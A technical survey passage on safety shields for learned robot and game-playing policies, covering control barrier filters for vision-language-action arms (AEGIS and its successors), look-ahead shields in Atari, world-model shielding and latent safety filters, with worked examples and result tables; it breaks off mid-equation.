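VSRL suits a robot whose designers know in advance which objects are dangerous and can train a detector on pictures of them. Nobody can list the dangerous objects in advance for a general-purpose robot arm in a kitchen, because they change with the instruction. An arm told to put a bowl on a cabinet must touch the bowl and avoid the milk carton beside it, and the next instruction may reverse the two. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) presents a shield for such robots called AEGIS (Action Execution Guarded by Invariant Safety). A vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, identifies the hazard. Depth cameras then measure it, and a control barrier function keeps the gripper away from it. Several successors followed in 2026.

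### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is an end-to-end policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot commands. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe three components that modern VLA models share. A visual encoder turns each image into a list of feature vectors, a large language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder converts the result into commands, such as a velocity for the gripper. Many models return a chunk of several future actions from one image, so the robot acts for a short time without using a new image.

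Most of the training is imitation. Developers start from vision and language components trained on internet data and fine-tune them on recorded demonstrations, for example from people steering a robot by remote control. One common collection holds about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. The usual method, behaviour cloning, minimises

L(θ) = −E[Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, l)]

where θ stands for the network's weights, l is the instruction, o₁ to oₜ are the observations so far and aₜ is the demonstrator's action. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to what the demonstrator did. It has no term for safety, so the model learns to avoid a collision only if the demonstrations happen to show how. Some developers then fine-tune the model with reinforcement learning, as in SafeVLA and ShieldVLA, which appear at the end of this section.

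The proof for AEGIS, like VSRL's, does not depend on the policy's weights, so the shield applies both during and after training, whether the policy learns by imitation or by reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues tested it only on policies with fixed weights. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a related filter on a wheeled robot with several navigation policies. Across three simulated scenes, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 62 to 89 per cent for a policy trained by imitation, and from 50 to 85 per cent for one trained by reinforcement learning.

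### The barrier condition and the closest safe action

VSRL replaces a blocked action with a random safe one. A barrier filter instead computes the safe action closest to the policy's proposal. Suppose the robot moves according to

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change and u the command. The designer chooses a function h that is non-negative exactly on the safe set, such as the distance to an obstacle minus a required clearance. This h is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the robot has at least one command that satisfies

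∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often α(h) = kh for a rate constant k. With that choice, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−kt). So h can shrink but cannot fall below zero, and a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

At every step the filter solves a quadratic program, which means that it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints:

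minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to the barrier condition

If the policy's command satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter adds the smallest correction that makes the command satisfy it. For a single constraint a·u ≥ b, that correction is (b − a·u_policy)/‖a‖² times the vector a.

If a robot is 1.0 metre from an obstacle, the required clearance is 0.2 metres and the rate constant is 1 per second, then h is 0.8 metres. When the robot approaches at speed v, h falls at the rate v, so the condition is v ≤ 0.8 metres per second. The filter reduces a proposed speed of 1.5 metres per second to 0.8 and leaves a proposed speed of 0.5 unchanged. As the robot gets closer, the cap falls in proportion to h, and at 0.3 metres from the obstacle it is 0.1 metres per second. Sideways motion does not reduce h, so if the robot proposes 1.5 metres per second towards the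 obstacle and 0.4 sideways, the filter reduces the first to 0.8 and leaves the second unchanged.

In the example, the robot can change its speed instantly, which is roughly true of a slow arm but not of a car. For a vehicle that needs room to brake, h must depend on its speed. The braking invariant from VSRL gives h = d − ε − v²/(2B), which is positive when full braking still stops the vehicle in time.

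The filter also acts at intervals rather than continuously. If the robot holds a speed of kh for T seconds, h falls to (1 − kT)h, so kT must not exceed 1. AEGIS uses k = 10 and acts 20 times a second, so kT is 0.5.

### A correction for bounded perception error

If the distance of 1.0 metre is an estimate that may be off by 0.1, the obstacle could be 0.9 metres away. The filter must then cap the speed at 0.7. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend barrier functions to systems whose state estimates contain errors of this kind. Suppose the true state lies within ε of the estimate x̂. Let L₁, L₂ and L₃ be the fastest rates at which ∇h·f, α(h) and ∇h·g can change as the state changes. A command is then safe for every state the robot could be in if

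∇h(x̂)·(f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) + α(h(x̂)) ≥ ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖)

The right side is the most that the error could change the left side. In the example, L₂ is 1 and the other two are zero, so the condition becomes −v + 0.8 ≥ 0.1, which again caps v at 0.7. The term with ‖u‖ matters when the effect of a command is uncertain, for instance because the robot's heading is not known exactly. Larger commands then require a larger margin. That term also makes the constraint curved, so the filter needs a more general solver than one for quadratic programs.

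Dean and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated Segway. They also used it to work out how much perception error a controller can tolerate, which gives developers of the learned perception system a target. But someone still has to supply ε, which has the same weaknesses as the bound on detection error in VSRL.

### How AEGIS turns an instruction into a barrier

AEGIS needs the shape and position of one hazard, and it gets them in five steps:

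1. The vision-language model GLM-4.5V receives the instruction and a camera image. Its prompt asks for the single most critical obstacle, described by colour and type and preferably taken from a prepared list. A typical answer is "Red milk carton".
2. Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts text descriptions, draws boxes around matching objects in the image. AEGIS keeps the box with the highest confidence.
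3. Two depth sensors with different views of the scene give the distance to each visible point of the object. AEGIS converts these readings into points in space and merges them.
4. A cleaning program discards points outside the workspace, then the 20 per cent of points farthest from the centre, then everything except the largest cluster.
5. AEGIS computes the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining points. A second ellipsoid, with fixed semi-axes of 6, 12 and 11 centimetres, encloses the gripper.

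The barrier is the gap between the two ellipsoids along some direction n that points from the gripper towards the obstacle:

h = n·(c_obstacle − c_gripper) − r_gripper(n) − r_obstacle(n)

Here c is the centre of an ellipsoid and r(n) is how far it extends from its centre in the direction n. If h is positive, a flat plane fits between the two ellipsoids and they cannot overlap. For example, suppose the obstacle's centre is 30 centimetres from the gripper's, and the obstacle extends 5 centimetres towards the gripper. If the gripper extends 12 centimetres towards the obstacle, the gap is 13 centimetres. If the gripper turns so that it extends only 6 centimetres in that direction, the gap grows to 19. The quadratic program can therefore avoid a collision by turning the gripper as well as by slowing it. It also adjusts n at every step, because a badly chosen plane would make the gap look smaller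 than it is and slow the robot unnecessarily.

The filter takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, less than 2 per cent of the control cycle. In the simulations, the gripper's velocity is 0.2 times the command, so if each component of the command lies between −1 and 1, the top speed along one axis is 0.2 metres per second. With a rate constant of 10, the barrier then limits a head-on approach only when the gap is below 2 centimetres. The robot can therefore move almost freely, but the ellipsoids have to be accurate to within a centimetre or two, or large enough to allow for the error.

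### What the theorem covers

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never touches the obstacle if AEGIS has identified the right hazard and each ellipsoid fully encloses the object it represents. The gap between the ellipsoids is positive at the start, and the quadratic program enforces the barrier condition, which keeps the gap from becoming negative. Since the ellipsoids do not overlap, neither do the gripper and the obstacle inside them.

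The proof also assumes that the obstacle stays still, the arm carries out the filtered command exactly, and the filter always finds a solution, though the theorem does not list these conditions. In this motion model, the last condition follows from the first, because a zero command leaves the gap to a motionless obstacle unchanged and is therefore always safe.

Every step before the barrier relies on unverified trained networks and rules of thumb. VSRL assumes a numerical limit on position error, which an engineer can at least compare with test data. AEGIS instead relies on a vision-language model to correctly identify the object the robot might hit. If the model selects the sugar bowl when the robot is about to hit a wine glass, the theorem applies only to the sugar bowl and doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid the glass.

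The cleaning step can break the second condition even when the model names the right object. A frying pan's handle may supply fewer than a fifth of the pan's points, all far from the centre. The program would then delete the handle's points, and the fitted ellipsoid might not reach the handle's end. AEGIS has no term for perception error like the one Dean and colleagues propose. Its only protection against such errors is that an ellipsoid usually extends beyond the object inside it.

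### Results on SafeLIBERO

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, which they built from LIBERO, an existing set of simulated table-top tasks. For each of 16 tasks, they made one scene with an everyday object near the target and another with an object in the arm's path, giving 32 scenes. Each method ran 50 episodes per scene, with varied object positions. AEGIS filtered the commands of π0.5, a current VLA model. The baselines were π0.5 without a filter and OpenVLA-OFT, a model with a different architecture. Hu and colleagues ran every method twice, once with the gripper able to move but not turn and once with it able to do both.

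| Method | No collision, moving only | Task success, moving only | No collision, moving and turning | Task success, moving and turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 15.1% | 22.8% | 11.3% | 26.2% |
| π0.5 | 18.7% | 50.9% | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% | 68.9% | 67.5% |

The paper prints 5.7 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT in the third column, but its results for the four groups of tasks average 11.3 per cent, which is the figure used here.

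Task success rose with the filter, which is unusual for a safety mechanism. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to fewer collisions, because the unfiltered arm often knocks over the obstacle, which then hides or blocks the target. But on the longest tasks with a turning gripper, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent. The filter sometimes pushes the arm into positions that are rare in the model's training data, such as unusual heights, and the policy may not recover.

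The theorem rules out collisions, but they occurred in 31 per cent of episodes with a turning gripper. Hu and colleagues attribute them mainly to the perception steps and add that the barrier does not protect the rest of the arm. They also plot h during a run and show that it stays positive, which confirms that the solver works. But h measures the gap between the estimated ellipsoids, so it would also stay positive if the gripper hit an object whose position AEGIS had estimated wrongly.

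Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, ran AEGIS again from its public code, with a different vision-language model to name the hazard. It collided in 30.75 per cent of 1,600 episodes, almost exactly the original rate, so the result is reproducible. They also built their own version and separated the causes of failure:

| Protected parts | Collisions, hazard estimated from images | Collisions, exact hazard geometry |
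|---|---|---|
| Gripper only | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm | 25.2% | 14.4% |

When the filter protects only the gripper, giving it perfect knowledge of the hazard prevents less than a third of the collisions, so perception errors explain less of the problem than Hu and colleagues suggest. Even when the filter has exact geometry and also protects the forearm, one episode in seven ends in a collision. Some of these collisions may be trivial, because the benchmark's software counts one whenever the hazard moves more than a millimetre in total, even without contact.

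### Moving hazards and the rest of the arm

AEGIS measures the hazard once, at the start of an episode, so the barrier does not follow a hazard that moves. Motion also changes the barrier condition, and standing still is no longer always safe. In the one-dimensional example, an obstacle approaching at 0.3 metres per second accounts for part of the permitted closing speed, so the robot's speed cap drops from 0.8 to 0.5 metres per second.

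Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter follows the hazard with optical flow, a fast method that tracks small patches of an image from frame to frame. It protects the arm with five ellipsoids, each with its own constraint in the same quadratic program. In six test conditions, five of them with a moving hazard, the collision rate was 65.6 per cent without a filter, 35.7 per cent with AEGIS and 27.3 per cent with their filter. The share of episodes that completed the task without a collision was 29.4 per cent without a filter, 44.9 per cent with AEGIS and 50.4 per cent with their filter, but the difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. On a small physical arm, their filter reduced the episodes in which the arm touched the hazard from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16.

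Agarwal and Raghunathan prove that the barrier conditions keep the modelled ellipsoids apart if the hazard is fixed and the geometry is exact. The working system meets neither condition, and they are clear that its results are purely empirical. The tracker updates the hazard's position every quarter of a second. A hazard in their tests can move 12.5 millimetres in that time, and the quadratic program has no term for the hazard's speed. If the program has no solution, the robot carries out the policy's original command without filtering it. This is dangerous because the lack of a solution often means that a collision is close.

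*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vision-language model with a signal from inside the policy. Transformer networks such as π0.5 contain many attention heads, each of which weights the parts of an image differently. Park and colleagues found a head whose weights concentrate on the object the robot is about to handle. Their filter, KNOWS, reads this head at every step to identify the target and treats every other object in the scene as an obstacle. Reading the head takes 0.8 milliseconds, so the filter can update the target during an episode, for instance when the robot has picked up a bowl and turns to a cabinet.

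Their comparison method, a stand-in for AEGIS, uses exact simulator data to place one obstacle at the start and never updates it. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision, averaged over four groups of tasks.

| Hazard | No filter | Obstacle fixed at start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still, near the target | 87.6% | 17.8% | 23.6% |
| Still, in the arm's path | 77.0% | 23.9% | 31.3% |
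| Moving | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% |

The 43 per cent improvement that Park and colleagues report is the difference of about 44 percentage points in the last row. When the hazards are still, KNOWS does somewhat worse than the comparison method, which has the advantage of exact data. Unlike Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter, KNOWS stops the robot when no safe command exists.

Park and colleagues call their barrier a practical margin, not a formal certificate. The geometry is sound, since a positive gap along any direction proves that two ellipsoids do not overlap. But the filter enforces only a linear approximation of the gap over each step, and it covers only the gripper. The choice of target is also no better verified than in AEGIS. Park and colleagues selected the attention head using four episodes, and if that head ever points to the hazard, the filter removes the hazard from its list of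 obstacles.

### A filter distilled into a network

All these filters need depth sensors. Yoo and colleagues built one that runs on an ordinary colour camera. They used distillation, which means training one system to copy another. The teacher is a barrier filter in a realistic simulation, with access to the exact positions of walls and obstacles. The student is a neural network that receives three recent images, the robot's speed and the proposed command, and learns to output the command the teacher would choose.

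A student cannot copy decisions that depend on things it cannot see. Yoo and colleagues therefore let the teacher react to a pedestrian only if the pedestrian appears in one of the student's three images. The teacher also receives an outdated estimate of the pedestrian's velocity and adds a safety margin to allow for the error. Without this margin, the student's rate of collisions with people rose from 10.8 to 15.3 per cent.

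Across all simulated scenes and policies, 53.0 per cent of runs were free of collisions without a filter, 86.1 per cent with the student and 91.5 per cent with the teacher. On a real robot, 39 of 90 unfiltered runs and 71 of 90 filtered runs were free of collisions. The student is more convenient than a quadratic program, but it loses the guarantee. No solver checks its output against a constraint, so the barrier theorem applies only where the student copies the teacher closely enough, and nobody has bounded the copying error. Yoo and colleagues also trained each student in the scene where they tested it, on data from the same policies. Barrier functions learned in the latent space of a world model face a similar problem.

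### A safe next action can leave no safe future

A robot can satisfy the barrier condition near a stationary obstacle by never moving, without doing its task. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, argue that a filter should also check whether an action leaves the policy able to finish its task safely. They call an action a safe dead end if it breaks no rule now but leaves the policy no chance of safe completion later. AEGIS's trouble with unfamiliar arm positions is a problem of this kind. Agarwal and Raghunathan also measured this problem, finding that episodes that avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.5 per cent without a filter to 21.9 per cent with five protected ellipsoids.

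In the simplest version of their theory, the ideal weight of an action is the policy's probability of choosing it multiplied by the probability that the policy then completes the task safely. Suppose the policy chooses action A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, but completes the task safely after A in 10 per cent of cases and after B in 60 per cent. The weights are 0.07 and 0.18, so the robot should choose B, although a filter that checks only the next step would accept A.

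Nobody can compute the second probability exactly during operation, so the practical method, VICS-G, estimates it from recent events, such as repeated failed moves. It reconsiders the policy's choice only when one of a few warning signs appears. In six simulated household settings, it reduced the average safety cost by 1.9 to 57.5 per cent, while task success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unmodified policy. These reductions are useful, but VICS-G does not certify safety. It addresses a weakness of barrier filters but does not replace them, because a robot needs both a safe next step and a route to its goal.

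### Training safety into the policy

The alternative to a filter is to train the VLA model itself to behave safely. According to *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026), SafeVLA treats fine-tuning as a constrained MDP and adjusts the weight of the safety cost during training. This can teach the robot to plan a wide route around a hazard or keep its elbow tucked in, neither of which a filter on the gripper can do.

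The results are good. Nguyen and colleagues ran both the ordinary and the safety-trained SafeVLA models without any filter:

| Task | Average safety cost, ordinary | Average safety cost, safety-trained | Success, ordinary | Success, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 1.66 | 0.40 | 89.4% | 92.5% |
| Find an object | 7.97 | 1.12 | 78.0% | 85.0% |
| Fetch an object | 15.05 | 3.47 | 48.8% | 57.0% |

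Safety training cut the cost by more than three quarters in every task and also increased success. But the remaining cost is well above zero, and no part of the system checks whether the next action will add to it.

Despite its name, ShieldVLA also has no shield at run time. Tayal and Nambi train a second network, the safety critic, to estimate whether the robot can still avoid every future violation. Training improves only the reward while the critic's value is above a threshold, and only safety when it is below. The critic learns from a vision-language model that scores each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. Averaged over five environments, ShieldVLA's safety cost was 57 per cent lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

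Tayal and Nambi state that the critic's equation identifies exactly the situations in which safety is still possible, although they acknowledge that a trained critic only approximates its solution. The stated equation is not exact either. It sets the value of an action to

(1 − γ)ℓ + γ·min(ℓ, V′)

where ℓ is the current safety margin, V′ the best value available at the next step and γ the discount factor. Suppose the robot now has a margin of 1 but cannot avoid a small violation at the next step, with a value of −0.05. With γ = 0.9 the result is 0.1 − 0.045 = 0.055, which is positive, so a threshold of zero would classify the situation as safe. A discount factor closer to 1 or a higher threshold reduces the problem.

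Developers can combine the two approaches. When Nguyen and colleagues added VICS-G to the safety-trained SafeVLA models, the remaining cost fell by a further 13 to 24 per cent. A barrier filter could be added to such a model in the same way, and it would have fewer commands to correct if the policy rarely steered the robot towards a hazard.

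## Shields that look ahead in Atari games

VSRL and AEGIS both rely on a formula for how things move, such as a stopping distance or a barrier. Nobody has written such a formula for most Atari games, but the game program itself is an exact model. Agents act on screen images from an emulator, which is software that reproduces the Atari 2600 console. A shield can copy the emulator's state, try an action in the copy and check the result. Researchers can therefore use Atari to measure how much a shield gains from a perfect simulator and how much it loses when a learned world model replaces the simulator.

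### Safety rules that trained agents break

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) defines 43 safety properties for about 30 games. Some are general, such as not losing a life. Others are specific to one game, such as not overheating the gun in Assault by firing too often, or not missing all the pins in Bowling. A program uses the life counter, the score or the colours of certain pixels to label each moment of play as safe or unsafe.

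A property is shallow if the player could always have avoided a violation by acting differently within the last ten frames. Overheating is shallow because not firing is always safe, but missing all the pins isn't, since the ball rolls for hundreds of frames after the throw.

The games and the trained agents are deterministic. The only randomness in these tests was a delay at the start, when the emulator did nothing for one of 30 possible lengths of time. Each delay leads to exactly one course of play, so 30 runs, one for each delay, prove that the agent satisfies the property if none contains a violation. This proof holds only when the starting delay is the sole source of randomness. Many Atari experiments use "sticky actions", which repeat the previous action with a probability of 25 per cent at each step. The possible courses of play then branch at almost every step, and 30 runs no longer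 cover them.

Giacobbe and colleagues checked seven implementations of five well-known training algorithms against 43 properties, which gave 301 combinations of agent and property. The agents satisfied the property in 72 of these (24 per cent). Twenty-four properties, including the simple one about overheating, failed for every agent, and only four held for every agent. Agents with higher scores were usually safer (the correlation was 0.69), but an agent with a high average score can still have rare failures or failures that lose few points.

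### Searching the emulator before each action

The bounded-prescience shield searches the game's future up to H steps ahead. It permits an action only if at least one sequence of H actions starting with it stays safe. Among the permitted actions, it takes the one the agent rates highest. If it finds no safe sequence, it allows the agent's original choice.

An Atari player has up to 18 actions at each step, so a full five-step search covers up to 18⁵ sequences (about 1.9 million). The shield usually checks far fewer, because it tries the agent's preferred actions first and searches further only if they lead to a violation.

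Giacobbe and colleagues added a shield with H = 5 to trained agents from two of the algorithms, DQN and IQN. Both agents then satisfied all the shallow properties in every run without retraining, and a horizon of three steps was enough to achieve this. The shield helped much less with the harder properties. DQN violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, both with and without the shield, and IQN violated 21.

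This shield copies the game's state directly from the emulator instead of inferring it from an image. Its predictions are therefore free of the detection errors and perceptual aliasing that limit every shield that relies on a camera. Its main weakness is that it looks only a limited number of steps ahead.

### A failure beyond the horizon

Suppose a robot stands beside a conveyor belt that is eight squares long and ends in a vat of acid. The belt moves one square per step, and the robot cannot get off it. If the robot steps onto the belt at step 1, it reaches the eighth square at step 8 and the acid at step 9.

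A shield with H = 5 checks only steps 1 to 5, when the robot is still on the first five squares, so it permits the move. At step 5 the acid comes within the horizon, but by then every sequence of actions ends in the acid. The shield can prevent the failure only if its horizon extends from the last choice that could have avoided it to the failure itself, which is nine steps here. With 18 actions, a full search of nine steps covers about 200 billion sequences, and the Bowling property would need a horizon of hundreds of frames.

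VSRL's braking rule avoids this problem because its inequality covers all future time without any search. However, someone must first derive the inequality from the equations of motion.

### Imagined futures in place of the emulator

A robot in a kitchen has no emulator that a shield could copy to look ahead. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) replaces the emulator with a world model from the Dreamer family and calls this method latent shielding. The model's latent state has a memory, which carries information from earlier images, and a random part, which the model infers from the current image. The model also learns to predict the random part from the memory alone, so it can generate, or "imagine", a future without further images. The paper adds a network that labels each latent state as safe or unsafe.

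Before each action, the shield from He and colleagues simulates several possible futures. If the share containing an unsafe state exceeds a threshold, the shield checks other actions until it finds one with a safe simulated future. If it finds none, it picks an action at random. The researchers report fewer violations during training than without the shield, but state that the method gives up the formal guarantees of earlier shields.

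The agent also starts training without a shield. An untrained label network might label every state unsafe and stop the agent from exploring, so He and colleagues switch the shield on only when the world model's errors level off. The label network learns from violations that the environment has marked, so an agent that starts with no data has to commit some violations before its shield can predict any.

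Approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), which Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) presented in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, refines the idea with a newer world model, DreamerV3. It works as follows:

1. The world model combines the current screen image with its memory to form a latent state.
2. From that state it plays the proposed action and then follows the agent's policy, up to a total of 15 steps. It does this m = 512 times with different random outcomes.
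3. It adds up the predicted cost of violations in each future. A safety critic, a network that estimates later costs, extends the check to 30 steps, or two seconds of play.
4. The shield calculates the share of futures without a violation. If the share is at least 1 − Δ + ε, it permits the action. Otherwise a backup policy, which the algorithm trains only to minimise cost, chooses the action.

Here Δ is the accepted probability of a violation within the horizon, and ε is a margin for errors in the estimate. Goodall and Belardinelli set Δ to 0.1 and ε to 0.09, so at least 99 per cent of the futures must be safe. With 512 futures, six imagined violations are enough to trigger the backup policy.

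AMBS estimates how often the agent's own behaviour would lead to a violation without intervention, whereas the bounded-prescience shield needs only one safe continuation. AMBS may therefore block a harmless action because the agent would make a mistake ten steps later, even if the shield could still have corrected it then. It also hands control to the backup policy without checking that this policy is any safer.

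### Sampling error and model error

Let μ be the probability that the next n steps are safe, and suppose for now that the futures come from the real game. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, then limits the error of the estimated share:

P(|estimate − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

Setting the right side equal to an accepted failure probability δ gives the number of futures:

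m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.09 and 95 per cent confidence, this is 3.689/0.0162, so 228 futures are enough for one decision, however complicated the game. A training run in these experiments has ten million decisions. To be 95 per cent confident about all of them together, δ must be 0.05 divided by ten million, which raises m only to 1,223. About five times as many simulated futures per decision can therefore keep sampling error within this bound for the whole run.

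Sampling more futures does not correct errors in the world model. If the model's training data lacks a certain enemy, all 512 imagined futures may look safe, and Hoeffding's inequality then shows only that violations are rare in the model. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), which describes the forerunner of AMBS, proves its bound only for the true game dynamics and leaves model error to future work.

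The AMBS paper adds an assumption to close this gap. In every state, the learned probability of any event at the next step must be within α of the true probability, where α ≤ ε/n. With ε = 0.09 and n = 30, the limit is 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. The theorem allows half of ε for model error and half for sampling error, which raises the required number of futures to 2 ln(2/δ)/ε², or 911 at 95 per cent confidence. With the 512 futures that AMBS uses, the formula gives only about 75 per cent confidence per decision.

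The assumption is also slightly too weak. The proof takes the model error over n steps to be at most αn/2, which is 4.5 per cent when α is 0.3 percentage points and n is 30. But if the model misses a real risk of 0.3 per cent at every step, it misses a risk of 1 − 0.997³⁰, or 8.6 per cent, over 30 steps. The bound fails because the proof compares the average distributions of states, whereas safety depends on every state along a path. Halving α to 0.15 percentage points repairs the argument.

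Even the weaker limit is hard to confirm. For a simple grid world with four possible next states and four actions, a formula in the same paper requires about 11.5 million trials of each action in a state to reach 0.3 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Atari has far too many states for such counts. DreamerV3's training reduces the mismatch between predicted and actual latent states. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that this mismatch limits the error in the true state if the latent state retains all the relevant history. But training reduces the average mismatch in situations the agent has visited, while the theorem requires a limit for every state. The safety critic adds another error that neither bound covers.

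### Violations and scores

Goodall and Belardinelli trained agents on five games for ten million steps each, with sticky actions. They compared AMBS with plain DreamerV3 and with a DreamerV3 agent whose objective includes a weighted penalty for violations, as in constrained-MDP methods. The table gives total violations during training and the best score in any episode.

| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, penalty | Violations, AMBS | Best score, no shield | Best score, AMBS |
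|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, by 21 per cent (Enduro) to 97 per cent (Kung-Fu Master). The penalty was much less reliable and coincided with more violations in two games. But in Enduro, Rainbow, an older algorithm with no safety mechanism, had 108,000 violations, fewer than AMBS.

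These reductions are useful but far from a hard constraint. With AMBS, the agent still committed a violation about once a minute in Kung-Fu Master and once every five seconds in Enduro. The Enduro rate is 0.4 violations per 30 steps, which exceeds the 10 per cent risk target unless many violations come in clusters, for instance because one crash lasts several steps. The totals include early training, when the world model was still poor, and Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the method offers few guarantees then.

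The scores are weak evidence that shielding improves play, because each figure comes from a single training run and a run's best episode depends partly on luck. In Seaquest, the best score rose thirtyfold with AMBS but fell from 11,400 to 7,040 with its forerunner, which used an older world model and a stricter rule about surfacing. Violations fell with the forerunner too, from 15,697 to 4,889. It is therefore more credible that shielding reduces violations than that it improves play.

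### Checking for a way back

Recovery-based shields address both the short horizon and the unchecked backup policy. Before permitting an action, such a shield checks whether the backup policy could then return the system to a known safe region. On the conveyor belt, the backup policy cannot do this even from the first square, so the shield blocks the first step at any horizon. If the horizon is too short, a recovery-based shield may block safe actions, whereas the bounded-prescience shield can allow unsafe ones.

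*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies look-ahead shielding to systems with unknown dynamics. It learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The shield permits an action at step t only if, with probability at least 1 − εₜ, the backup controller can return the system to an invariant set within N steps without leaving the safe set. If the system starts in the invariant set, the total probability of a violation is at most the sum of the εₜ. For example, allowing a risk of 0.001 per cent at each step keeps the total risk over 1,000 steps to at most 1 per cent.

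This result holds only if the Gaussian process estimates its own uncertainty correctly, which takes some data. The designer must also supply the backup controller and an invariant set, and prove that the controller keeps the system inside that set whatever the disturbances. That proof requires knowing a good deal about the dynamics, at least near the system's resting point. Goodall and Belardinelli report no violations in simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, but their agents received slightly noisy positions and speeds, not images.

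*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, October 2026) also learns the backup policy. It trains one policy for reward and another to minimise the probability of ever breaking the safety rule. The rule can depend on past events, as in the earlier example of a valve that must stay open for three seconds. If the transition probabilities are known, the shield guarantees the chosen safety level from the first step of training. Otherwise it estimates either those probabilities or the risk from experience, so its protection depends on how much it has already learned.

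The proofs for RECREG cover only problems small enough to list every state in a table. Goodall and Belardinelli also outline a version for larger problems that uses DreamerV3, which can take images as input. They report that it reduces violations, but its guarantee requires a correctly calibrated world model, the same unverified assumption that AMBS relies on.

### Planning for the worst plausible probabilities

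AMBS treats its world model as correct and allows a fixed margin for error. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead use data to work out how wrong each transition probability could be. Their shield uses a robust Markov decision process, which gives a set of possible probabilities for each transition, and the shield assumes the worst of these. The shield also keeps a budget for the remaining probability of a violation.

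Suppose the risk budget is 5 per cent and an action sometimes leads to a risky state, from which even the best behaviour fails in 30 per cent of cases. In 100 recorded trials, the action led there 10 times. If the true frequency is also 10 per cent, the risk is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 per cent, which is within the budget. But with only 100 trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 23.6 per cent for the true frequency at 95 per cent confidence. The worst-case risk is then 7.1 per cent, so the shield blocks the action. If 1,000 trials show the same 10 per cent frequency, the upper limit falls to 14.3 per cent and the worst-case risk to 4.3 per cent, so the shield permits the action.

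Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield allows exactly the policies that are safe in the robust model. The safety guarantee also holds for the real system, during and after training, if the sets contain the true probabilities, which they do with a confidence that the designer chooses. In their experiments, shields that treated estimated probabilities as exact could violate the safety requirement. The method needs transitions recorded before training, from earlier operation or a simulator, and collecting them must not cause harm.

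It also needs a finite model, or a function that assigns each true state to one of finitely many abstract states. Like most tools for computing shields, it does not work directly on images. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a library for which the user supplies a model of the environment and a short program that converts each observation into a state of that model. In a grid world, the program may only have to read the agent's coordinates. For a camera image, it would have to contain an object detector, and the shield's guarantee would then depend on that detector, as it does in VSRL.

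## Safety filters learned inside a world model

A shield that relies on an object detector or a finite model cannot handle a hazard that nobody can describe in terms of positions. When a robot lifts an open bag of sweets, whether they spill depends on how the soft bag folds, how full it is and how fast the robot pulls. An engineer would struggle to write equations for this, but anyone can tell from a photograph whether there are sweets on the table. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a shield called a latent safety filter, which learns what a failure looks like from images labelled in this way and uses a world model to work out which actions lead to one.

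### The encoder, the dynamics and the failure classifier

The world model's encoder combines the current image with the model's own prediction to produce a latent state z. Its dynamics model then predicts the next latent state from z and an action. Both learn from recorded images and actions, without measurements of the true state. In simulation, Nakamura and colleagues used a Dreamer-type recurrent model, whose encoder learns by reconstructing images. On a real robot, they used DINO-WM, which takes its image features from an existing vision network and learns only the dynamics.

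A third network, the failure classifier, gives each latent state a margin ℓ(z), which should be positive for safe states and negative for failures. Its training minimises

(mean over safe images of max(0, δ − ℓ(z))) + (mean over failure images of max(0, δ + ℓ(z)))

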